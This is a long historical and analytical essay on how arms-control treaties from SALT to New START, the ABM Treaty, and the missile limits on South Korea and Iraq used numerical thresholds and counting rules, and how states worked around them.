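A country can get around caps on each type of missile by introducing new types. SALT II therefore allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. It treated an ICBM as new if it differed from every earlier one in number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5 per cent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight.

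For a missile with a throw-weight of 600 kilograms, the test allowed a change of 30 kilograms in either direction. A version with 625 kilograms would count as the old missile, and one with 635 as a new one. The other side had to detect this difference by tracking test flights and intercepting radio signals.

The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its one permitted new type of missile. It also began testing the SS-25, a smaller, single-warhead missile that could be fired from a mobile launcher. It described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The Soviet designations, RS-12 for the SS-13 and RS-12M for the SS-25, reflected this.

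By 1985 the Reagan administration was reporting to Congress that the SS-25 was a forbidden second new type because its throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5 per cent. The Soviet government answered that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight. Whether the SS-25 was allowed therefore depended on the throw-weight of a missile the Soviets had designed long before the 5 per cent test existed.

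The Americans also argued that the SS-25 violated SALT II even if it was an existing type, as Moscow maintained. The treaty prohibited certain single-warhead ICBMs of existing types from carrying a warhead that weighed less than half the throw-weight, to stop a country from testing a missile with one small warhead when it could carry several. The Americans said the SS-25's warhead was too light to meet this requirement.

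A percentage threshold is only as precise as the figure it starts from. SALT II's data exchange listed numbers of launchers and bombers but not throw-weights, so the two sides had no agreed starting figure for the SS-13. The SS-25 could therefore be a legal workaround or a breach, depending on whose estimate was right. Either way, the disagreement damaged the limits as a whole. Reagan cited Soviet non-compliance when he announced in 1986 that the United States would no longer keep to SALT II, and that November it exceeded the 1,320 ceiling by fitting one more bomber with cruise missiles.

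### START I and warheads by type

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, was their first strategic arms agreement to limit total warheads. It gave each side seven years to reduce to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads, no more than 4,900 of them on ballistic missiles (U.S. State Department, *START Treaty*). It also limited each side to 154 heavy ICBMs with a total of 1,540 warheads, or ten per missile.

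The 1991 START I treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and the parties multiplied that number by the missiles deployed to count each side's warheads. They listed the numbers for existing types in a shared database. For a new type, the number was the most warheads with which the owner had tested it. On-site inspections, which the Soviet Union now accepted, let each side check that the other's missiles did not carry more than their assigned number.

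The drafters added a minimum warhead count for new missile types, in case a country tested a large missile with few warheads and later added more. The minimum was 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it, rounded down. For a new missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 300 kilograms, 1,600 divided by 300 is 5.33, so the missile counts as carrying at least five warheads, even if its owner has only tested it with three. The formula did not automatically apply to missiles with a fundamentally new front section, and the treaty limited each side to two such types.

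START I also directly capped the combined throw-weight of each party's deployed ballistic missiles at 3,600 tonnes. The Soviet total was then nearly twice that. The cap dealt with the issue that the SALT I negotiators had tried to settle through silo dimensions. A country could still choose large missiles, but each one used up more of its allowance.

A party that took warheads off its missiles could claim a lower assigned number, but only within limits, because it might later put them back. The two sides could remove no more than 1,250 warheads from the count in this way. A party that took more than two warheads off each missile of a given type had to destroy the platforms that held them and fit new ones. Missiles of the same type with different numbers of warheads could not share an ICBM base.

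The counting rule for bombers was much more generous. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers with such missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. SALT II had allowed up to 20 of these missiles on a B-52. With that many each, 150 American bombers would carry 3,000 warheads but count as 1,500.

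Governments have usually defended this discount by arguing that bombers take hours to arrive and can turn back, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. The rule favoured bombers, and it also meant that the 6,000 ceiling did not measure how many warheads each side could deliver.

START II, signed in 1993, would have banned all MIRVs on land-based missiles, a salient threshold in Schelling's sense, but it never came into force. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each promised to reduce to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, but the treaty had no detailed counting rules.

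### New START and the bomber rule

START I expired in December 2009. Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed its successor in April 2010. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), available in "The World and Japan" Database, limits each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

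New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each ballistic missile, whereas START I had counted each missile as "associated with" an assigned number, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A country could now take warheads off a missile and get full credit. To let the other side check, the treaty text in "The World and Japan" Database gives each party the right to inspect missile, submarine and air bases and confirm the number of warheads on deployed missiles.

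New START counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, whatever it could carry. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* notes that the limits covered only bombers equipped for nuclear weapons. The two sides did not normally keep nuclear weapons loaded on their bombers, so an inspector who counted actual weapons would usually have found none. Counting each bomber as one was a compromise between zero and its full load.

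A hypothetical force illustrates how much the count depends on the counting rule. It has 100 silos, each holding a missile of a type tested with ten warheads but now carrying four, and 50 American bombers, each carrying 20 long-range cruise missiles. It can deliver 400 + 1,000 = 1,400 warheads.

| Agreement | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Silos | 100 launchers |
| SALT II | Silos and bombers | 150 launchers and bombers |
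| START I | Ten warheads per missile and ten per bomber | 1,500 warheads |
| New START | Four warheads per missile and one per bomber | 450 warheads |

START I's counting rules come closest to the actual total, but only because they overcount missile warheads by roughly as much as they undercount bomber weapons. New START's rules count missile warheads exactly but omit 950 bomber weapons.

Critics said at the time that the bomber rule made the treaty's reductions look larger than they were. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* disputed the claim that the treaty cut warheads by a third. A party already at the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range would have to remove only 150 of 1,700 warheads, or less than 9 per cent, and because of the rule it might not have to remove any. Edelman's CSBA paper makes the same point and adds that Russia did eventually increase its warheads.

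The criticism is arithmetically correct, but its importance depends on what the parties wanted to limit. If they mainly feared a sudden missile attack, the exact count covered the weapons that mattered most. If they wanted to limit the total destruction each side could cause, the bomber rule left much of it uncounted.

### New kinds of weapon

On 1 March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear-capable weapons, including four that the Carnegie Endowment (2019) calls "exotic". Avangard is a missile-launched warhead that glides through the upper atmosphere at very high speed. Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In July 2019 Russia had 1,461 warheads counted under New START, only 89 below the limit. Its 524 deployed missiles and bombers were well below the limit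 of 700.

New START covered the Avangard glider because Russia put it on the SS-19, which the treaty lists as an existing Russian ICBM under its Russian name, RS-18. The missile counted as one deployed ICBM and the glider as a warhead, and Russia showed the system to American inspectors in 2019. Russia did not claim that Avangard was exempt, though a lawyer could have argued that a weapon that does not follow a ballistic path for most of its flight falls outside the definition of a ballistic missile.

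Army Recognition's *Some Russian arms do not fall under New START treaty* points out that Kinzhal was not a strategic weapon under the treaty because it lacks intercontinental range. Poseidon and Burevestnik were harder to classify. Russia presented both as intercontinental weapons, the danger New START addressed, but neither is an ICBM, a submarine-launched ballistic missile or a heavy bomber. Russia held that the treaty did not cover them. American officials pointed to Article V, which lets a party that believes "a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" raise the question in the treaty's consultative commission.

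The article only gives a party the right to start a discussion. It does not require the other side to count the weapon or stop building it, and counting it would have needed either Russian consent or an amendment that both countries ratified. SALT II had been firmer with some weapons that were still hypothetical, banning launchers on the seabed, nuclear weapons in orbit and long-range ballistic missiles on surface ships. Such bans cover only weapons that drafters can imagine, and none had listed a nuclear-powered torpedo.

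Poseidon and Burevestnik would be cases of substitution. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2019 that neither was likely to be deployed in New START's lifetime, even with an extension, so the gap mattered more for a successor treaty than for New START. A paper from NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, also examined what these systems would mean for future arms control. Some experts, according to Edelman, wanted the Biden administration to use the 2021 extension as leverage for negotiations on them. The administration agreed to the full five years without conditions.

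### The expiry of New START

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The next month, a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces with the United States (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*).

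These events exposed a weakness in counting actual warheads, which was more accurate than using START I's assigned numbers but needed more cooperation. The Americans could still count silos and submarines by satellite, as they had in 1972, but without inspectors they could no longer check how many warheads a particular missile carried. The assigned numbers would have lasted better, because they depended on the type of missile and its tests.

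New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and the parties had used it in 2021. Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the limits for another year while they negotiated, according to *State Department Official*. The United States did not accept. Axios reported on the day of expiry that the two were moving closer to an arrangement to keep observing the treaty. But on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said, "I know of no such agreement", RFE/RL reported. Moscow said that it would respect the old limits if Washington did.

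Both governments had once observed SALT II for years without ratifying it. In 2026, the United States objected to New START's scope. Donald Trump wanted a new and better deal that included China, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject. Its source said that Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives.

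On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement laid out no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the number of long-range nuclear weapons that any of the three may deploy, and they are not negotiating one.

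In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the organisation's director, Daryl Kimball, proposes that Britain, France and these three countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The promise addresses the problem that MIRVs created in 1972. A country with spare room on its missiles can add warheads much faster than it can build silos, and satellites will not show the added warheads. Without inspections, the other countries would have to trust that it was keeping its promise.

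A three-way ceiling would also raise the dispute over ratios that ended the naval treaties. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). If all three accepted New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could more than double its stockpile and still comply. A ratio that kept China at its present share would be an unequal limit, like the 60 per cent that Japan accepted in 1922 and rejected in 1934. Trump said before the summit that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and called cuts on that scale "a hard thing" for him to make.

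## The line between strategic and shorter-range missile defence, 1972–2002

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the companion to SALT I, limited the systems the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down each other's long-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the two agreements belonged together because a country facing a strong defence would probably build more missiles to overwhelm it.

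### The numbers of 1972

The 1972 treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have a radius of up to 150 kilometres and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles. A 1974 protocol cut the number of areas to one each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota, but *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1994), a US government fact sheet, lists it as inactive since 1976.

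To keep engineers from getting more out of 100 launchers, the drafters banned launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time, rapid reloading, and interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. SALT I, by contrast, did not limit the number of warheads on offensive missiles. The drafters also banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, leaving only fixed sites on land.

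An interceptor also needs a radar to find its target, and large radars take years to build. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompany the treaty set a general limit of three million on the "potential" of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. Potential is the average power a radar emits in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres, so a radar with a 100-square-metre antenna could emit up to 30,000 watts, and one with a 300-square-metre antenna up to 10,000.

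The product of a radar's power and antenna area is a good proxy for its search range, because an engineer cannot escape the limit by trading one for the other. The distance at which a radar can search a given patch of sky for a given warhead rises with the fourth root of the product, so doubling the distance takes sixteen times the product. The measure leaves out the receiver and the computer behind the antenna, which engineers kept improving.

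The parties exempted radars that tracked objects in space or helped to verify agreements, and they allowed early-warning radars on a country's border if they faced outward. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a very large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, and said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States said it was an early-warning radar, which the treaty did not allow so far inland. Both sides accepted that the radar exceeded the treaty's threshold of three million watt-square metres, so they argued about its purpose. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that it broke the treaty.

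### Lasers and Agreed Statement D

The negotiators of 1972 also tried to provide for defences not yet invented. In Agreed Statement D, they said the parties would discuss specific limits on any future ABM systems "based on other physical principles" and adopt those limits by amendment. A laser that destroyed warheads would be such a system.

The clause became important after 1983, when Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defending the whole country, partly with weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of systems based on new physical concepts and restricted only their deployment, a position that became known as the broad reading. On the narrow reading, which earlier administrations had given Congress, the ban on developing and testing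 space-based and mobile systems covered every technology, so a laser defence could be tested only at a fixed site on land.

Supporters of the broad reading argued that if the treaty's definition of an ABM system already included future technologies, Agreed Statement D would have no purpose. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a paper of May 1987, makes this point. Opponents of this reading pointed to the definition, which describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The word "currently" suggests that the list was only an example. On this view Agreed Statement D still had a purpose, because it stopped a country from deploying a new kind of defence at a fixed site before the parties had agreed on limits.

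Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. His memorandum, also titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, called the legal question ambiguous. The negotiating record showed that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and that the Soviets had resisted. But he warned that the broad reading would weaken the American case on Krasnoyarsk. That case depended on reading the radar exemption in light of the whole treaty, while the Soviet defence, like McFarlane's argument, relied on the words of a single statement. Nitze added that the narrow reading already allowed everything in the planned five-year, $26 billion programme.

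The administration then maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but kept its programme within the narrow one. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in July 1993.

Nitze also looked for a numerical solution. He and the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had discussed capability thresholds for lasers and other new technologies, modelled on the radar limit. Each side would be free to test below a threshold, and above it they would agree on what counted as an ABM test. According to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* from early 1987, John Rhinelander, a lawyer on the 1972 delegation, supported the approach. He thought the real issue was what counted as a component of an ABM system. The two governments never agreed on any thresholds.

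### A ban without a speed

The 100-interceptor limit would have meant little if either side could convert its other missiles into ABM interceptors. Robert Bell, a White House official, recalled in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1995) that the Soviet Union had 10,000 anti-aircraft missiles and that the Americans wanted to guard against a hidden defence built from improved versions of them. In Article VI, the parties therefore promised not to give other systems "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and not to test them "in an ABM mode".

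They did not define a strategic missile for this purpose, and according to the 1994 fact sheet, both sides knew they were leaving the line undefined. SALT I set a minimum range of 5,500 kilometres for land-based strategic missiles but none for missiles on submarines, which could approach the enemy's coast. It counted the Soviet SS-N-5, a submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres.

John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate in 1972 that an interceptor tested against a target faster than 2 kilometres per second was an ABM. Bell describes this as a personal view that Foster then wrote into internal guidance, while the Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon used the figure only to decide which tests needed closer review. The two governments agreed on a definition of ABM testing in 1978 but kept it secret.

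In the 1980s the Reagan and Bush administrations told Congress that the Soviet Union might have broken the ABM Treaty by giving its SA-10 anti-aircraft missile the ability to stop strategic missiles. They relied on their own analysis of what the missile could do and had seen no test that showed this ability.

### From range to speed

Speed matters to the defender because a faster warhead leaves less time to find and hit it, and speed depends mainly on range. A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes and then coasts, so it must reach a higher speed to travel farther, and its warhead re-enters the atmosphere at nearly that speed. If we ignore the air and the height at which the engines stop, the lowest speed *v*, in kilometres per second, that will carry a warhead over a range *d* is given by

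*v*² = 125 × *s* / (1 + *s*), where *s* = sin(*d* / 12,742).

Here 12,742 is the Earth's diameter in kilometres, 125 is that diameter times the acceleration due to gravity, and the angle is in radians. For a range of 3,500 kilometres, *s* is 0.271, so *v*² is 125 × 0.271 / 1.271 = 26.7 and *v* is about 5.2 kilometres per second.

| Range | Example | Speed | Time to cover 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
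| 420 km | Target at Foster's limit | 2.0 km/s | 50 seconds |
| 1,400 km | Soviet SS-N-5 | 3.5 km/s | 29 seconds |
| 3,500 km | Chinese CSS-2 | 5.2 km/s | 19 seconds |
| 10,000 km | Intercontinental missile | 7.2 km/s | 14 seconds |

These estimates are close to the reported peak speeds of about 5 kilometres per second for the CSS-2 and at least 7 for modern strategic missiles. Because speed rises much more slowly than range, an intercontinental missile that flies nearly three times as far as a CSS-2 is only about 40 per cent faster. A defence that can reliably stop the CSS-2 may therefore have some chance against the larger missile.

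### Why the gap mattered in the 1990s

By the 1990s the superpowers had retired their short-range submarine missiles, while China had built the CSS-2 for regional use. A line at 1,400 kilometres, the range of the SS-N-5, was now well below the range of every modern strategic missile, and many regional missiles exceeded it.

In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot interceptors had limited success against them. The United States was already developing better defences. The Army's THAAD interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second, and the Navy was considering interceptors that flew at 4 to 4.8. Testing these interceptors against a missile like the CSS-2 would require targets much faster than an SS-N-5, and Russia could call that an ABM test. If it counted as one, the treaty would prohibit THAAD, because THAAD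 was mobile and the treaty banned mobile ABM systems.

In December 1993, Clinton decided that the United States would propose counting a shorter-range defence as an ABM only if its owner had tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second (White House, *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-17*, 1993). Bell defended the proposal by arguing that no rational military would spend billions on a defence it had never tested for the job. This standard was more lenient than the one Washington had applied to the SA-10.

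Russia feared that the Americans could use these systems against its missiles even without testing them for that purpose. It proposed a speed limit of 3 kilometres per second for both targets and interceptors, and restrictions on the number and location of the systems. The Americans rejected the interceptor limit because it would have stopped the Navy's programme.

### The agreements of September 1997

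After nearly four years, the two sides agreed to deal separately with interceptors above and below a speed of 3 kilometres per second. On 26 September 1997 they signed two statements with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had also been part of the Soviet Union.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest test target | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest-range test target | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
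| Interceptors in space | Not covered | Banned |
| If tests stay within these limits | The system complies with Article VI | Each party judges compliance for itself |

The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) deemed interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second compliant with the ABM Treaty, provided they were not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges over 3,500 kilometres. THAAD, at 2.8 kilometres per second, was under the speed limit. The two limits on targets are nearly equivalent, since by the formula above a missile whose warhead travels at 5 kilometres per second has a range of about 3,200 kilometres.

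Faster systems got no such guarantee. In the commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997), the parties promised to consult about them as the technology evolved. The United States had already decided on its own review that the Navy's system, with an interceptor just under 4.5 kilometres per second, complied with the treaty. Some Russian observers argued that neither country could deploy a faster system without the other's agreement. The physicist Lisbeth Gronlund complained that Washington seemed ready to proceed simply by declaring its programmes compliant.

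American supporters of arms control also objected to the 5-kilometre-per-second line, because interceptors would lose effectiveness gradually against faster targets, not all at once. The 1972 treaty had forbidden giving even one interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile, and they disliked that the parties now ruled out only systems that posed a "realistic threat" to the other's whole force. Republicans in Congress worried instead that the administration would weaken American systems to avoid arguments with Russia.

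### Withdrawal

The statements could take effect only together with a memorandum naming Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors in the ABM Treaty. Under pressure from Congress, Clinton agreed to submit these documents to the Senate, but he would not do so until the Russian parliament had approved START II. Some Republicans hoped to use the debate on the memorandum to attack the whole ABM Treaty. The Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000. Its law, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), allowed Russia to leave START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty. By then Clinton was seeking larger changes to the ABM Treaty, and he left office without submitting the agreements.

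He wanted those changes to allow a defence of the whole United States against a small attack. *How a Limited National Missile Defense Would Impact the ABM Treaty* (Gronlund and Lewis, 1999) lists the planned stages as 20 to 100 interceptors in Alaska, then 100, then 250 divided between Alaska and North Dakota. The second stage would have had 100 interceptors at one site, exactly the number the treaty allowed, but it would still have broken the treaty because Article I prohibited any defence of the national territory and Alaska was not a permitted site.

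George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. In the diplomatic notes reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, his government said that the Soviet Union no longer existed, that relations with Russia were cooperative, and that other states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and, in some cases, long-range missiles. It did not accuse Russia of a violation or mention the demarcation line. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which could penetrate missile defences.

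Technology contributed to this. Missiles had spread to countries outside the treaty, which no limit between two parties could have prevented, and North Korea's test of a long-range rocket in 1998 strengthened the case for a national defence. Advances in interceptors had also reopened the question of Article VI, and the long dispute gave the treaty's opponents repeated chances to attack it.

A change of policy explains the withdrawal better. The Clinton administration said that all six of its main shorter-range programmes could go ahead under the 1997 agreements, so by then the gap in the treaty was not stopping them. The treaty still blocked a national defence, which the parties had ruled out on principle in 1972. American officials had been moving away from that principle before the Soviet collapse. The delegation to a treaty review in the late 1980s had instructions, printed in the State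 Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, not to endorse mutual vulnerability as a workable long-term basis for security. Outside government, a study group at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, recommended in 1995 that the United States overturn the treaty, according to the foundation's own *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*.

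The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations also drew opposite conclusions from much the same technology. In 1995 Bell argued that Russia might become a threat again and that without the treaty the United States would need more than the 3,500 warheads START II allowed. Bush assumed the old hostility was over. Engineers had not found a defence that made the old limits pointless, either. A decade after the withdrawal, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Little to Show for a Decade Without the ABM Treaty* argued that lightweight decoys could still fool the American system, because in space they follow the same path as a warhead.

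Russia renounced START II the day after the ABM Treaty ended. When the United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, they acknowledged in the preamble that offensive and defensive arms were linked but set no limits on missile defence programmes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* notes.

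## Missile range and payload limits, 1979–2026

The 1997 statements on missile defence limited the range of test targets as well as their speed. Several other agreements use range, sometimes together with payload (the weight a missile carries to its target), to separate permitted missiles from forbidden ones. Unlike its length, a missile's range changes with its payload and flight path.

### Why one missile has many ranges

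A ballistic missile's range depends mainly on its speed when the engine stops, which is roughly

*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁) − *w*,

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the missile's mass at launch, *m*₁ its mass once the propellant has burned, and *w* the speed lost to gravity and air resistance. A lighter warhead reduces both masses by the same amount, which raises the ratio between them and so the final speed.

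A hypothetical missile carries 4 tonnes of propellant and weighs 1 tonne empty. Its exhaust travels at 2.2 kilometres per second, and it loses 0.7 kilometres per second to gravity and air resistance. With a 1-tonne warhead it reaches 2.2 × ln(6/2) − 0.7 = 1.7 kilometres per second, which gives a range of about 310 kilometres under the formula relating speed to range in the account of missile defence above.

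| Warhead | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 1.7 km/s | 310 km |
| 500 kg | 2.2 km/s | 490 km |
| 250 kg | 2.5 km/s | 650 km |
| None | 2.8 km/s | 880 km |

The same engine and tanks give a range of 310 kilometres or of more than 600, depending on the warhead. These are upper estimates, because a real missile may become unstable with a light nose.

Range also depends on the flight path. Over short distances, it is roughly proportional to sin 2*θ*, where *θ* is the angle at which the missile starts to coast. Range is greatest at 45 degrees and half as great at 75, so a missile that could fly 600 kilometres will land 300 kilometres away if its owner flies it at the steeper angle. Foreign observers can still calculate the full range if their radars track the whole flight.

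Iraq exploited the trade-off between payload and range during its war with Iran in the 1980s. Both countries had the Soviet Scud-B, which could hit Baghdad from Iran but not Tehran from Iraq. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Missile Program Profile*, Iraqi engineers cut the Scud's tanks in half and inserted extra sections, which made room for 1,040 kilograms more propellant. They used three Scuds to make two of the new missiles, called Al Hussein. According to one analyst, they also cut the explosive from 800 kilograms to 190.

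| | Scud-B | Al Hussein |
|---|---|---|
| Propellant | about 4 tonnes | just over 5 tonnes |
| Payload | about 770 kg | 300 to 500 kg |
| Range | 280 to 300 km | 600 to 650 km |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Al Hussein / al-Husayn* puts the Al Hussein missile's payload at 300 to 350 kilograms, while the Wisconsin Project gives up to 500. Iraq first fired the missile at Tehran in February 1988.

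Iraq's nuclear weapons designers also faced this trade-off between range and payload. According to a history by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq from 2002, their device weighed more than 2 tonnes in 1988, too much for any Iraqi missile to carry the required 650 kilometres. They set out to make it lighter while missile engineers worked on three ways to deliver it: a new missile that could carry at least a tonne almost 1,200 kilometres, a version of Al Hussein that could carry a tonne up to 650 kilometres, and an almost unmodified Scud-B with a range of only 300 kilometres.

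### South Korea's guidelines

In 1979 the United States gave South Korea the missile technology it wanted, on condition that South Korea limit its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres and a payload of 500 kilograms. Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) explains that the limits were meant to build confidence that South Korea, which had ended a nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s, could not build a plausible nuclear missile. Because the guidelines limited both range and payload, engineers could not gain range by making the warhead lighter.

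| Date | Limit on ballistic missiles | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km with 500 kg | American technology in return for restraint |
| January 2001 | 300 km with 500 kg | South Korea's entry into an export control group, the Missile Technology Control Regime |
| October 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg, more at shorter ranges | North Korean attacks in 2010 |
| November 2017 | 800 km with any payload | North Korea's sixth nuclear test |
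| July 2020 | 800 km; solid fuel allowed in space rockets | South Korea's plans for surveillance satellites |
| May 2021 | None | A long-standing South Korean request |

The text of the guidelines is still classified, and published accounts differ on some dates. Most, including Yang's *South Korea Regains Missile Sovereignty... 'Monster Missile' Emerges*, date the 300-kilometre limit to 2001, but Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021) dates it to 1997.

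The 300-kilometre figure matched the export control group's threshold. The 800-kilometre figure was based on geography, since a missile with that range could reach all of North Korea from the southern city of Daegu. South Korea asked for it after North Korea sank one of its warships and shelled one of its islands in 2010. The two governments also let the payload exceed 500 kilograms at less than the full range, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Domestic Goals Override Foreign Policy Headwinds*. This sliding scale reflected how missiles work, because one that can carry 500 kilograms for 800 kilometres can carry a heavier load over a shorter distance without any change to its engine.

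In 2017 the United States and South Korea removed the payload limit on South Korean missiles but kept the range limit. South Korea then built the Hyunmoo-4, which reportedly carries 2,000 kilograms for 800 kilometres. The Carnegie Endowment estimated that it would fly more than 1,000 kilometres with half that payload, a range for which South Korean officials had earlier sought approval. After 2017 South Korea could test a missile powerful enough to fly that far and still comply, as long as the missile carried a heavy payload and flew no farther than 800 kilometres. The United States had consented to this, so it was hardly an evasion, but North Korea and China could no longer tell from the remaining limit how far South Korea's missiles could go.

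The range limit did not cover cruise missiles, which fly on wings like small aircraft. While South Korea's ballistic missiles were limited to 300 kilometres, it developed the Hyunmoo-3, a cruise missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres (Wikipedia's *South Korea Ballistic Missile Range Guidelines*). This is a clear case of substitution, although a cruise missile arrives much later than a ballistic one and is easier to shoot down once detected.

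The 2020 revision concerned fuel for space rockets, in which South Korea had until then used only liquid fuel. Crews can store a solid-fuel rocket ready to fire, which makes it useful as a weapon. Kim Hyun-chong, a presidential security adviser, compared launching a small satellite on a liquid-fuel rocket to delivering a bowl of noodles in a ten-ton truck. The Carnegie Endowment thought the change mattered less than the Hyunmoo-4 missile, which already used solid fuel.

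Presidents Moon Jae-in and Joe Biden ended the US–South Korean missile guidelines on 21 May 2021. *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (Kim, 2021) quotes the South Korean prime minister's claim that the country had "complete missile sovereignty" for the first time in 42 years. The two governments gave up limits that engineers had not made useless. North Korea had yet to test a Scud in 1979, but by 2017 it was testing nuclear weapons, so the United States had steadily less reason to restrict South Korea's missiles.

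### The 150-kilometre limit on Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council prohibited Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, but it did not specify a payload. Iraq could therefore keep its missile engineers working on shorter-range weapons, and the people who had run its earlier programmes continued to direct them.

Iraq also hid some of this work from the inspectors. From 1991 to 1993, it disguised its development of a missile called the J-1 as work on a missile it had declared. Iraq said the J-1 had never flown more than 134 kilometres, but the inspectors believed it could exceed the limit.

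Iraq's main declared missile, the Al Samoud, used the engine of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The inspectors added a limit on the missile's width as a second proxy. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, they told Iraq in 1994 to keep the diameter under 600 millimetres because they judged that a nuclear warhead would not fit on a narrower missile. An Iraqi warhead design from before the war needed 800 millimetres.

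After inspectors left in 1998, Iraq widened the Al Samoud missile from 500 to 760 millimetres to make the Al Samoud 2. At the same length, the wider missile could hold (760/500)² = 2.3 times as much propellant. *Iraq's al-Samoud* (Washington Institute, 2003), by former Pentagon official Richard Speier, cites an estimate that an improved version of the 500-millimetre missile could fly 230 kilometres with its full 300-kilogram payload and 300 kilometres with 200 kilograms.

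Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 27 January 2003, their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq had tested the Al Samoud 2 missile to 183 kilometres and the solid-fuel Al Fatah to 161 (Blix 2003, *An Update on Inspection*). The inspectors learned of the tests from Iraq's declarations. According to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, the Al Samoud 2 had exceeded 150 kilometres in 13 of 40 tests and the Al Fatah in 8 of 33.

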